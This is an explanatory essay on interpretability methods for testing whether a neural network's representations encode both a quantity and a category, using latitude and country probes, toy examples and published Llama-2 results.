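# Testing whether a learned representation encodes both a continuous quantity and a category

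## What does it mean for one representation to encode a quantity and a category?

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, and the activations for a given input are the network's representation of that input at that layer. When a language model processes the name "Tromsø", each layer produces perhaps several thousand numbers. Those numbers may carry information about both the city's latitude, which is a quantity, and its country, which is a category. Similarly, a vision network's activations may carry information about both an object's size and its class. So may a generative model's latent code, the compact vector from which it generates an image. Neurons in the brain may respond to both a reward's value and the side on which it appears.

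In transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, each layer adds to what earlier layers produced, and the running total is called the residual stream (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Every layer adds to it through an attention module, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron, which transforms the information at each position. Since information can persist from layer to layer, a quantity such as latitude may be present at many layers at once and in different forms, so a claim about "the representation" has to name the layer.

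A representation x with n activations is a point in a space with n axes. A direction is a list of weights w, one for each axis. The sum w·x + b (each activation times its weight, plus a constant) measures how far along the direction the point lies. If this number tracks latitude across cities, the direction is a readout of latitude. A subspace is the set of points that can be reached by combining a few directions. Reading out the country usually requires a subspace, because a linear classifier computes a score for each country along a separate direction and picks the highest.

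Much of this work rests on the linear representation hypothesis. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* as the view that a representation is a sum of directions, one for each concept present, and that a linear map can read out any concept's value. They also caution against taking it too literally, because the language model Llama 3.1 8B represents ages, temperatures, days of the week and colours along manifolds, which are smooth, low-dimensional curves or surfaces. These manifolds are often curved. A linear readout can still work if the curve is gentle, but it can miss a good deal on a circle.

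Nobody knows the right weights in advance, so researchers fit them. A probe is a simple model that they train to predict a variable from representations of some inputs and then score on others. People often use the word for classifiers only, but, as *Beyond Decodability* (2026) points out, the target need not be categorical. Latitude calls for regression and country for classification. The usual score for a classifier is its accuracy; for a regression it is

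R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the predictions) / (variance of the quantity).

A probe scores 1 if its predictions are perfect, 0 if it always guesses the mean latitude, and below 0 if it does worse than that.

A good probe score shows that a simple readout can extract the information. Whether that counts as "representing" latitude depends on the field. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) compares how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use the word, and finds that some require only that an internal state carry information, some that the information be useful or in a usable format, and some that the system actually use it. For example, the retina's output carries information about which object a person is looking at, but a linear readout could identify the object only after much more processing.

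### Four claims

The sentence "this representation encodes latitude and country" can therefore mean at least four things. In rough order of strength:

1. Recovery: one probe predicts the quantity from the representation, and another predicts the category.
2. Joint encoding: the representation carries information about each variable beyond what the other implies.
3. Separability: the way to read one variable does not depend on the value of the other.
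4. Separate use: the network draws on each variable in its own right, so that changing one of them inside the network changes the behaviour that depends on it and leaves the rest alone.

Whether a quantity can be recovered from a representation depends on the kind of readout. Su and Zhang (2026), in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, give a simple example of information that no readout can turn into a good prediction. If a quantity is as often negative as positive and a representation holds only its square, the representation carries plenty of information about the quantity, but no readout can distinguish 3 from −3. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that the information is absent, and a failed linear probe is even weaker evidence.

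A probe can recover both a quantity and a category from a representation that encodes only one of them, because the two tend to be correlated. For example, Norwegian cities lie far north and Kenyan cities lie near the equator. If a representation encoded only the country, a probe could learn each country's average latitude and score well on a mixed list of cities, even though it would predict the same latitude for Oslo (60° north) and Tromsø (almost 70°). Similarly, a probe could tell Norway from Kenya using a representation that encoded only latitude.

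*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) measures what a representation adds to a baseline variable by comparing the scores of two probes trained for the same target. One probe receives the baseline and the representation, and the other receives the baseline and zeros in place of the representation. With country as the baseline and latitude as the target, the difference in scores measures how well the representation places cities within their countries.

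The choice between recovery and this stricter measure can change a finding. Hewitt and colleagues applied both a standard comparison and their own method, conditional probing, to RoBERTa, a 2019 language model. The target was each word's part of speech, and the baseline was the model's context-free word embeddings. By the standard comparison, which subtracts the baseline's score from the representation's, information about part of speech declined in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the information already available in the embeddings declined, while the information the network had derived from context remained.

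A high probe score can also be weak evidence if a baseline scores nearly as high. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) re-examines probes that read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of the chatbot Llama-2-Chat with 94 to 98% accuracy. A classifier that saw only short strings of text from the conversations, not the activations, reached 92 to 98%. The people in these conversations were role-played to reveal the attribute, and Garg concludes that the scores can neither establish nor rule out an internal representation of the user. The baseline here is the input text rather than a second variable, but the same reasoning applies to latitude and country.

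No amount of information about a quantity and a category guarantees that a representation encodes them separably. For example, a network might encode latitude along one direction for Norwegian cities and along another for Kenyan cities. The representation would then carry information about both latitude and country, each beyond what the other implies, but a latitude readout fitted to Norwegian cities would be useless for Kenyan ones.

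Separate use concerns the network and not only the representation. Su and Zhang's example is again the shortest. Let the representation be (M, Z), with M and Z independent, and let the network's output be the sign of Z. A probe recovers M perfectly, and M makes no difference to anything the network does. This happens in trained networks as well. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, studied π0.5, a network that controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction. Their target was the fraction of the task still remaining, and a linear probe at an early layer predicted it with an R² of 0.95. When they swapped the object in the instruction (an apple for a pear) and left the images alone, the probe's output hardly moved, which suggests that it was reading the scene and ignoring the task. When they pushed the activations along the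 probe's direction, to add a fifth of a task's progress, probes at later layers registered no change and the robot's actions did not shift towards the later stage. An excellent readout had turned out to be a poor handle. (A different direction might have worked, of course. The experiment tested this one.)

The order of strength is only rough, because a variable can affect the output even where a probe can barely detect it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports this mismatch and its reverse in vision transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the tokens for the objects (the vectors for those parts of the image) with ones from another image changed the answer, though probes recovered little about the count there. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the object tokens, but replacing them no longer affected the answer. Showing that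 a model uses a representation therefore doesn't establish what information the representation contains.

Papers often treat evidence that a quantity and a category can be recovered from a representation as evidence that they are separable or used separately. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) says earlier probing studies were tempted to infer that recoverable information is used. The same problem arose earlier in neuroscience. Decoders can recover the category of a seen object from large parts of the human visual system, but only some of those regions predict how people categorise it.

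Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, tried to measure how often papers claim more than their methods support. They scored 185 claims from 50 papers on the internals of models, using a three-step scale that runs from observation through intervention to counterfactual. The wording of 53.5% of the claims was higher on the scale than the method used. For 12.4% the gap was two steps, and the typical case was a probe result reported with the verb "encodes". Language models did most of the scoring and agreed with one another only moderately, and a more lenient coding lowers the 53.5% to 47%. Many authors also use "encodes" as shorthand for "is decodable from". The figure measures how claims are worded and is little evidence of whether the findings are true.

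Nobody seems to have made a similar count for separability, but it is easy to infer separability from two successful probes. Each probe yields its own list of weights, and the two lists look like two separate places in the representation, so it is natural to report them as such.

### Four toy representations

Small examples show the differences precisely. The quantity t is uniform between 0 and 1, and the category c is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Each representation has three activations. In cases A and D, t and c are independent. In B and C, t determines c, which is 1 when t exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The last two columns apply the idea of conditional probing by giving what the representation adds about each variable when the probe already has the other.

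| Case | Representation x | R² of a linear probe for t | Accuracy of a linear probe for c | Gain in R² for t, given c | Gain in accuracy for c, given t |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A. Shared scale plus offset | (t, c, 0) | 1 | 100% | 1 | 50 points |
| B. Category only | (c, 0, 0) | 0.75 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| C. Quantity only | (t, 0, 0) | 1 | 100% | 0.25 | 0 |
| D. A separate scale for each category | (t, 0, 0) if c = 0; (0, t, 1) if c = 1 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 50 points |

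Only A and D encode a quantity and a category. But both probes do well in every row, so a researcher who looked only at those two columns would conclude that all four representations do.

In A, the first activation is the quantity and the second is the category, so both can be read directly. B encodes only the category, like the list of cities with only their countries. The best a probe on B can do is predict the mean of t in each category, which is 0.25 in one and 0.75 in the other. These predictions have a variance of 1/16, and t as a whole has a variance of 1/12, so the probe's R² is 0.75. Many papers would treat that as a good score, even though B is the same for t = 0.51 and t = 0.99.

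C is the reverse case. Its first activation gives t exactly, and a classifier gets c by checking whether that activation exceeds 0.5. C adds information about t beyond what c provides (the 0.25 that B lacks), but it adds nothing about c beyond what t provides. No other representation of these inputs could, because t determines c completely here. Adding a separate category axis to C would leave both probes' scores unchanged. Probes can detect joint encoding only on inputs where the quantity and the category vary at least partly independently, so the test depends on the choice of cities as well as the choice of probe.

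D passes both tests of joint encoding but still differs from A. The linear probe for t succeeds by adding the first two activations, since one of them is t and the other is 0 in either category. The third activation gives c. These scores don't show that D has two scales for t, one per category. The difference appears when the probe for t is fitted only on inputs with c = 0. Only the first activation can be nonzero for those inputs, so an ordinary regression biased toward small weights puts all its weight on that activation, and the probe returns 0 for every input with c = 1. The same experiment on A gives a perfect readout in both categories.

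Writing the two cases out as sums shows where the difference lies. With e₁, e₂ and e₃ for the three axes,

A: x = t·e₁ + c·e₂

D: x = t·e₁ + c·e₃ + ct·(e₂ − e₁)

A consists of one term that depends on t and another that depends on c. D also has an interaction term, the product ct, which moves the scale for t from the first axis to the second when the category changes. Separability in the sense of the third claim means that a change in t moves the representation in the same way whatever c is, and the interaction rules that out. D still has a formula that gives the correct t in both categories, so having such a formula is not enough for separability.

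Some brain recordings resemble D. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* (2026) notes that even when a linear transformation maps one condition's code onto another's, a decoder for the first may fail on the second, because the transformation may not preserve the axis that the decoder reads. The two scales can also meet at less than a right angle. *Semi-orthogonal subspaces for value mediate a tradeoff between binding and generalization* (2023) studies neural codes for the value of an option on the left or right, and tests a decoder from one side on the other. As its title indicates, the subspaces for the two sides are only partly distinct, which puts this code between A and D. A shared direction lets one readout work for both sides, while distinct directions help keep track of which value belongs to which side.

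The literature often describes such codes as factorised, invariant or entangled. A code is factorised when the two variables change the representation along directions that do not overlap, as in A. Measuring that overlap in thousands of dimensions is a separate problem. A code is invariant to a variable when the representation does not change with that variable, and so does not encode it. In B, the code is invariant to the quantity within each category. A code is entangled when one variable moves the representation along directions that the other also uses. In D, for example, switching the category at a given t shifts the point by (−t, t, 1), which affects both axes that carry the quantity.

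Factorised and invariant codes are easy to confuse, since either can give a clean readout of the category that ignores the quantity. *Neural population geometry* (2021) distinguishes them in recordings from the prefrontal cortex and hippocampus, where the code for a task's context is abstract enough to carry over between situations, but information about the other variables remains. An entangled code can still be readable, as in D, where both linear probes are perfect.

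## What can a pair of probes show?

Each toy representation had three activations and an unlimited supply of inputs. A layer of a language model has thousands of activations, and the dataset may contain no more cities than that. A regression with as many weights as cities can fit every latitude exactly, whatever the activations encode, so a good fit on the training cities is not evidence that they encode latitude. The evidence comes from the score on other cities, which is easy to inflate by accident.

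### Fitting the two probes

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most place names take several tokens, and the models process text from left to right, so the whole name is available only from its last token onwards. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran 39,585 place names through Llama-2, a family of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and saved the residual stream at that last token for every layer. Their probes for latitude and longitude improved over the first half of the layers and then levelled off.

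Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, re-examined these probes and chose the layer by validation within the training data. Picking the layer with the best test score would make the result look better than it is, because the highest of thirty noisy scores is partly luck. The latitude probe and the country probe also have to use the same layer. Otherwise, they are evidence about two different representations.

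The text around the name also affects the results, though studies disagree on how much. Gurnee and Tegmark found that asking for the coordinates before giving the name made almost no difference, while putting ten random tokens before it lowered R². In *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models* (2025), Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues found that using a question about the attribute instead of a bare name raised the average correlation between predicted and true values from 0.74 to 0.82 in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026), an invisible duplicate of the start-of-text marker left one probe at chance, and removing it changed both the chosen layer and the score.

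The usual probe for a quantity is ridge regression. For training cities with representations xᵢ and latitudes tᵢ, it finds the weights w and the constant b that minimise

Σᵢ (tᵢ − w·xᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖².

The first term is the squared error, and the second penalises large weights, since ‖w‖² is the sum of their squares. The usual probe for a category is logistic regression, which gives each country k its own weights vₖ and constant aₖ and turns the resulting scores into probabilities:

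P(k | x) = exp(vₖ·x + aₖ) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ·x + aⱼ).

It then minimises

−Σᵢ log P(cᵢ | xᵢ) + μ Σₖ ‖vₖ‖²,

where cᵢ is the true country of city i. The first term grows when the probe gives the true country a low probability.

With λ near zero the regression overfits the training cities, and with λ very large it predicts the mean latitude for every city. The researcher has to choose a value between these extremes using data that play no part in the final score. Gurnee and Tegmark used leave-one-out validation on the training set, which in effect refits the probe once for each city with that city left out. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) uses nested validation for probes that predict whether an AI agent will fail at a task. It splits the data into folds, splits each training fold again to choose the penalty, and keeps all runs of the same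 task on one side of every split. The same rule applies to any other step that learns from the data. If the researcher standardises the activations or reduces them to principal components (the directions along which they vary most), the means and components should come from the training cities only.

Probes on different representations also need similar numbers of inputs, because R² tends to rise with the number of activations a probe can use. Barenholtz therefore reduces every representation to 300 principal components before comparing them.

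Splitting the rows at random is often wrong, because the same entity can appear in both the training and test data. If Oslo appears in a training sentence and a different test sentence, the probe can identify Oslo and output the latitude it was trained on. Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, measured this effect for a nonlinear probe that predicts whether a model has answered a question about a person correctly. They scored it by AUC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing). The AUC was about 0.75 (the paper gives both 0.765 and 0.730) when they kept all questions about a person on the same side of the split, and 0.904 when they split by question. The two set-ups also averaged over different numbers of splits, so the overlap in people may not account for all of the gain.

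Other data sets leak much less. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), which probes how models handle errors in their own reasoning, grouping by question changed accuracy by under two points. A leak can also lower the score. The data in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* consisted of pairs of near-identical examples with opposite labels, and a row-level split often put one example from a pair in the training set and the other in the test set. The probe at one layer then scored 24%, far below chance, because the closest training example to a test example often had the opposite label. Keeping each pair on the same side of the split raised the score to 56%.

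When we split data into training and test sets, we have to choose carefully what counts as one item. Gurnee and Tegmark keep all places in the same New York complex in one set, and do the same with all the works of one creator. Splitting by city still puts Norwegian cities in both sets, so a probe can learn where Norway is and place an unseen Norwegian city there.

### Choosing the inputs

Toy cases B and C showed that no probe can separate two variables that always vary together. A researcher can avoid this by crossing the variables, so that every category covers the same range of the quantity. This is easy with synthetic inputs, because the researcher can render every object class at every size, or write each number both as digits and as a word. With cities, the researcher has to choose countries that span nearly the same latitudes, such as Chile and Argentina, and avoid pairs that don't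 overlap, such as Norway and Kenya.

Statisticians have designs that need fewer runs than testing every combination. *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failure* (2026) uses one to find which properties of an image cause a vision model's errors. Five properties that each take two values give 32 combinations, and the design needs only 8 of them to separate the five individual effects from one another. However, 8 runs can't separate those effects from interactions between pairs of properties. Only the interaction distinguished case D from case A, so a full crossing, which tests every combination, is better for testing joint encoding. It also helps with the reverse regression, which predicts the representation from the two variables. But it can produce odd inputs, such as an elephant the size of a mouse, which a network may represent differently from ordinary ones.

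Where crossing is impossible, the overlap between the variables belongs next to the probe scores. Takagi and colleagues show why. The year in which someone is born and the year in which they start work are strongly correlated, and a probe trained on the starting year predicted birth year better than the probe trained on birth year did. To find out what each probe was reading, they used partial correlation. Let t̂ be the probe's prediction, t its target and s the other variable. Then

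r(t̂, t | s) = [r(t̂, t) − r(t̂, s)·r(t, s)] / √[(1 − r(t̂, s)²)(1 − r(t, s)²)]

is the correlation that remains between prediction and target once s has explained what it can. For the starting-year probe in Llama 3.1 8B, the partial correlation with the starting year stayed below 0.2, while the one with birth year exceeded 0.4. So the "starting year" probe was mainly a birth-year probe.

Both of those variables are quantities. For a quantity and a category, the corresponding measure of overlap is the between-group share, η², the fraction of the quantity's variance that lies between categories. It is 0 if every category has the same mean, and it was 0.75 in cases B and C.

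### Putting R² and accuracy on one scale

If the latitude probe has an R² of 0.9 and the country probe is right for 90% of cities, we can't conclude that the representation encodes both equally well, because each score also depends on which cities are tested. Accuracy depends on how many countries there are and how common each is. A score of 90% is impressive with 150 countries, but if 90% of the cities are in one country, a probe could match it by always guessing that country. R² depends on the spread of the quantity. A probe with a typical error of 5 degrees has an R² of 0.96 when the cities' latitudes have a standard deviation of 25 degrees, but −0.56 when the standard deviation is 4 degrees, as within a single country.

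*Target Variable Engineering* (2023), a study of when to predict a number and when to predict a class, addresses the same problem with R² and AUC by dividing each score by the best value obtained for that metric. This gives both metrics a maximum of 1, but their baselines also need to be aligned, because a useless predictor gets an R² of 0 and an AUC of 0.5.

The control task was an early attempt at a baseline for probe accuracy. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, a language model from 2018. They then assigned every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and trained a second probe to predict these labels. Knowledge of language doesn't help with random labels, so the second probe can succeed only by memorising words. The gap between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity. Their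 linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26 points. Selectivity could also change which layer looked better. Accuracy was slightly higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was 5.4 points higher on the second.

Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, carried the idea over to geography, with a score for each kind of target. Their category was whether two countries share a border, and their quantities were coordinates and population. They shuffled the targets, retrained the probes ten times and averaged the results. For the quantities they reported

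1 − (error on the real task) / (error on the shuffled task),

which came to between 0.36 and 0.67 for the coordinates of cities. For borders, accuracy was 81 to 87% and the control scored about 50%.

That last figure is just chance. Hewitt and Liang's control probe could score 71% because most words in the test data had also appeared in training. When the data are split by item, the test items are new, so memorising random labels doesn't help, and the control adds little to a comparison with chance. For a quantity and squared error, the formula above gives a value close to R², since the best response to shuffled targets is to guess the mean.

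More structured controls are still useful. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether transplanting a state from a model's chain of reasoning will succeed. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could do well from a state's position in the chain alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. Probes trained on the real labels beat this control by an average of 0.28 AUC for one model and 0.26 for another. The same method would work for cities, by shuffling their latitudes within each country.

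Garg generalises all this with a floor and a ceiling. Let T be the target, O some simple information that the researcher chooses in advance, and I the whole input. The floor is the best R² that any predictor could reach from O, and the ceiling is the best that any could reach from I:

floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

Here E[Var(T | O)] is the variance in the target that remains, on average, once O is known. The difference between floor and ceiling is the headroom, and the normalised score is the share of it that the probe recovers:

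(R² of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

For a category, accuracy replaces R². To estimate the floor, Garg trains several kinds of predictor (ridge regression, a small neural network and two ensembles of decision trees) on O, picks the best on a selection set and scores it once on a third set. Garg estimates the ceiling the same way, using I instead of O. This fails for published language-model probes, because locating an unseen city from its name requires knowledge that the probe's training data don't supply, so Garg sets the ceiling to 1 for those probes.

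For Gurnee and Tegmark's probes, O was the spelling of the name, represented as counts of every string of two to four characters. The probe scores are for the smallest and largest Llama-2 models.

| Targets | Floor from spelling | Probe R² (7B / 70B) | Share of headroom (7B / 70B) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World places | 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.91 | 0.70 / 0.77 |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.80 / 0.86 | 0.63 / 0.75 |
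| New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22 / 0.36 | −0.17 / 0.04 |
| Death years of historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 / 0.83 | 0.46 / 0.58 |
| Release dates of songs, films and books | 0.16 | 0.79 / 0.89 | 0.75 / 0.86 |
| Dates of news headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 / 0.75 | 0.21 / 0.54 |

Spelling alone accounts for half to two-thirds of the raw R² on world and US places, since it often indicates the language and hence the region, and some of the names contain a state ("Iowa's Dallas County"). The probes still recover 63 to 77% of the remaining headroom, so the claim about places at those scales holds. Gurnee and Tegmark had also suggested that large enough models might form detailed maps of individual cities, but the New York results don't support this. The 70B model's score is within the floor's margin of error, and the 7B model's is below the floor.

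These shares are approximate. A stronger predictor from spelling would raise the floor and so lower the shares. The ceiling of 1 is probably too high, which would make the shares too low.

The two probes are easier to compare on this scale. Suppose a country probe scores 90% and a baseline using only spelling scores 80%. With a ceiling of 1, the country probe recovers half the headroom, while the coordinate probe on the 7B model recovers 70%, even though their raw scores are similar (0.90 and 0.88). The shares are still not in the same units, because squared error gives partial credit for a near miss, while accuracy gives none for answering Sweden instead of Norway.

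Beating a spelling floor doesn't show that the coordinates come from anything finer than the country, because a probe that perfectly identified only the country could beat it comfortably. Barenholtz uses a different baseline, static word vectors, which assign each word one fixed vector learned from the words that appear near it. For joint encoding, the most direct choice is to let O be the category itself, which makes the floor for the quantity exactly η². In case B, the probe only matches that floor and recovers none of the headroom, while in case C it recovers all of it. When O is the quantity instead, the floor for the category in case C is already 100%, so there is no headroom.

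Conditional probing uses a slightly different numerator, the gain in R² from adding the representation to the baseline. The two numerators agree if the representation keeps all the baseline's information about the target. Otherwise the conditional gain is larger, because the probe can take from the baseline what the representation has discarded. Dividing by the headroom matters when comparing two sets of inputs. Garg trained small transformers to pool the results of simulated studies, then changed the simulation so that the data carried less information about the probe's target. The headroom fell from 0.62 to 0.33 and the conditional gain from 0.58 to 0.31, while the share recovered stayed at 0.95. Judged by the conditional gain alone, the representation would have looked worse.

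### Linear and nonlinear probes

All of this assumes the probe can find the variable if it is there. Gurnee and Tegmark checked this by replacing their ridge regressions with small neural networks of 256 hidden units. R² rose only from 0.911 to 0.926 for world places in the largest model, and it dropped from 0.564 to 0.467 for headlines in the smallest model. A linear probe seems to be enough for these variables.

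A linear probe can also fail completely. One small text classifier detects eight properties of short texts, each with more than 95% accuracy. Linear probes on one of its hidden layers detected seven of the properties almost perfectly, but the linear probe for whether the text mentions a country had an AUC of 0.49. Linear probes alone would have suggested that the layer had discarded this information, but a nonlinear probe reached 0.99. The network had stored "country" on the same axis as "food". A text's position on that axis is positive if the text mentions food and negative if it doesn't. The position is close to zero if the text mentions a country and far from zero, in either direction, if it doesn't. The squared position alone detects countries with an AUC of 0.976. Food and country were independent in the test texts, so the network wasn't relying on a correlation between them.

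Quantities on a circle cause a milder problem. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) reads each digit of a number from an angle in the representation, and finds that this recovers numbers better than linear probes do. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) also finds digits in a circle and uses a similar probe, which converts an angle θ to the digit 10θ/2π. If the ten digits are evenly spaced around a circle, the best linear regression has an R² of only 0.63, because 9 lies next to 0, but a linear classifier with ten classes can get every digit right, because each digit is the furthest point in its own direction. A researcher who compared these two scores might conclude that the network treats digits as unordered categories, even though they lie in order around the circle.

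A more flexible probe avoids such misses but may compute the property itself instead of reading it from the representation. Researchers have probed Othello-GPT, a network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, for the state of each square. In Garg's replication, a linear probe scored 98.6% when the labels were "mine", "theirs" and "empty", relative to the player about to move. When the labels were "black", "white" and "empty", a linear probe scored 74.5% and a nonlinear one scored 89.2%. That gap doesn't show that the network's code for the board is nonlinear, because a disc's colour follows from its owner and whose turn it is, and the nonlinear probe could have been combining those two facts. The 74.5% isn't evidence of a board representation either, because a record of who placed each disc, ignoring later colour changes, is enough to score 80%.

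Hewitt and Liang's control task shows a similar danger. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on real parts of speech, 0.1 points above the linear probe, but it also scored 92.8% on random labels. Its selectivity was therefore 4.5 points, compared with 26 for the linear probe. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, then the most common way to restrain such probes, did not reliably raise selectivity.

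*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that researchers should use the best probe they can train rather than a weak one, because there is no real difference between reading a property from a representation and learning the task. This is right if the question is how much information a representation carries. But the paper also relies on the data-processing inequality, by which a representation computed from a text can't carry more information about anything than the text does. By that standard, the raw text is always at least as good as any layer. The layers can still make the information easier to use, but testing that requires restricting the probe.

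Selectivity is an imperfect way to choose how to restrict a probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that uses a trained prompt to get the language model itself to produce the label. The method scored 74% on the control task, where parts of speech are assigned at random. That score would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The control task is based on the assumption that the representation contains nothing about the random labels, but the labels depend on the word, which the representation does contain. Success on the task may therefore come partly from the representation.

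For a claim about latitude and country, it seems best to report a linear and a nonlinear score for each variable. If the two scores for a variable differ, the next step is to look for a simple form that closes the gap, such as a square, an angle or a different set of labels, and test a probe of that form on new cities. The floor should come from probes at least as flexible as the one under test, as in Garg's procedure. Otherwise a nonlinear probe could score above a linear floor only because it extracts information from the spelling that the linear probe missed.

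## Can category membership alone make a quantity look encoded?

Category membership alone can make a quantity look encoded, and the probe's score can be very high. Gurnee and Tegmark raised this problem in the paper that introduced the coordinate probes. Suppose a language model has a feature for each country, meaning a direction in which the activations shift when a place is in that country, and these directions are almost at right angles to one another. The representation would then identify each place's country but contain nothing about where the countries are. A linear probe could still predict a place's approximate coordinates by learning which coordinates go with each country.

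### A map made from a list of countries

Write uₖ for the direction of country k, scaled to length 1. If a representation encodes only a city's country, then every city in Norway has the representation x = u_Norway. The probe can use the weights

w = Σₖ mₖuₖ,

where mₖ is the average latitude of the training cities in country k. For a Norwegian city the readout is

w·x = Σₖ mₖ(uₖ·u_Norway) = m_Norway,

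because uₖ·u_Norway is 1 when k is Norway and 0 for every other country. The countries' positions come entirely from the training labels.

Right angles simplify the sum, but the argument doesn't require them. If the directions overlap, the regression can still fit every country's average exactly with different coefficients, provided that no country's direction is a linear combination of the others. Llama-2-7B has 4,096 activations per layer and there are only a few hundred countries and territories, so there are more than enough dimensions for this condition to hold.

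The R² of this probe is η², the share of the quantity's variance that lies between categories. For a quantity spread evenly over an interval, η² is easy to derive. An even spread over a length L has variance L²/12. Cut an interval of length 1 into K equal categories, and the total variance is 1/12, while the variance left inside each category is 1/(12K²). So

η² = 1 − [1/(12K²)] / [1/12] = 1 − 1/K².

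Two categories already give 0.75, which is where toy case B got its score. Three give 0.89, five give 0.96 and ten give 0.99.

Real countries overlap in latitude, so they predict it less accurately than the same number of separate bands would. Barenholtz computed η² for countries in Gurnee and Tegmark's world dataset as 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, about what five or six equal bands would give. Both values are higher than the 0.88 to 0.91 that the Llama-2 probes reached, so a model that represented only each place's country would beat the published results.

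The map would not be very precise, because an R² of 0.96 can still leave a typical error of 5 degrees, or about 550 km.

### Four checks

The first check needs no model at all. It is η² itself, computed from the labels:

η² = Σₖ nₖ(t̄ₖ − t̄)² / Σᵢ(tᵢ − t̄)²,

where nₖ is the number of cities in country k, t̄ₖ is their mean latitude and t̄ is the mean over all cities.

The second is the group-mean predictor, which predicts each test city's latitude as the mean latitude of the training cities in its true country. Its R² is usually close to η², though it can be lower if some countries have few training cities. A probe that beats this predictor must be using information finer than the country. If it falls short, it may be using only the country, or a real but noisy latitude scale.

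The third is the within-group correlation, which ignores differences between countries. Let dᵢ be city i's latitude minus the mean latitude of its country's test cities, and let d̂ᵢ be the probe's prediction minus its mean prediction for the same cities. Then

r = Σᵢ dᵢd̂ᵢ / √(Σᵢ dᵢ² · Σᵢ d̂ᵢ²).

For a probe that reads only the country, every d̂ᵢ is 0. (The formula then gives 0/0, which counts as a correlation of 0.)

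The last is the held-out-category test. For each country k, we fit a probe on the cities in all the other countries and use it to predict the latitudes of the cities in k. We compute a single R² over all the held-out predictions, because latitudes within one country vary too little for a separate R² to mean much. A probe that uses only country identity cannot predict the latitude of a new country. When Norway is held out, no training city has any component along u_Norway, so ridge regression gives that direction no weight and predicts the average training latitude for every Norwegian city.

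That uninformed guess scores below zero, because the training average leaves out the very country that the probe has to predict. For K categories of equal size, the pooled R² is

−η²(2K − 1)/(K − 1)²,

which is −0.56η² for five categories. A held-out score of −0.5 can therefore mean that the probe has no information about the new category, and not that it has learned something false.

The checks pick out different cases among the four toy representations:

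| Case | η² | R² of an ordinary probe | Within-group correlation | R² on held-out categories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A. Shared scale plus offset | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B. Category only | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | −2.25 |
| C. Quantity only | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D. A separate scale for each category | 0 | 1 | 1 | −3 |

B and D both fail the test on held-out categories, but only B has a within-group correlation of 0. Failing the test therefore doesn't show that the quantity is missing, so the result should be read alongside the within-group correlation.

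A success on new categories also needs a baseline. Austrian place names look German, so a probe with no access to a language model could put Austria near Germany from the spelling alone. Garg uses a "transfer floor", which is the score of a spelling baseline trained on the same groups as the probe and tested on the same unseen group. In one example, probes for whether a statement is true were trained on number comparisons and scored 97% on Spanish–English translations, where the transfer floor was 49%.

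### Gurnee and Tegmark's held-out blocks

Gurnee and Tegmark ran the held-out-category test on all six of their datasets. They left out one country, US state, New York borough, century, decade or year at a time, and compared the errors on that block with those on the same block under the ordinary split. They measured proximity error, which for Oslo is the share of all places whose predicted positions are closer to the real Oslo than Oslo's own predicted position is. A perfect probe scores 0 and random predictions score 0.5.

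| Dataset | Block left out | Llama-2-7B, ordinary → held out | Llama-2-13B | Llama-2-70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World places | Country | 0.071 → 0.170 | 0.068 → 0.156 | 0.071 → 0.164 |
| US places | State | 0.144 → 0.192 | 0.144 → 0.189 | 0.121 → 0.188 |
| New York City places | Borough | 0.331 → 0.473 | 0.319 → 0.470 | 0.262 → 0.433 |
| Historical figures | Century | 0.129 → 0.133 | 0.121 → 0.126 | 0.115 → 0.119 |
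| Songs, films and books | Decade | 0.147 → 0.158 | 0.141 → 0.152 | 0.105 → 0.122 |
| News headlines | Year | 0.258 → 0.264 | 0.223 → 0.235 | 0.182 → 0.200 |

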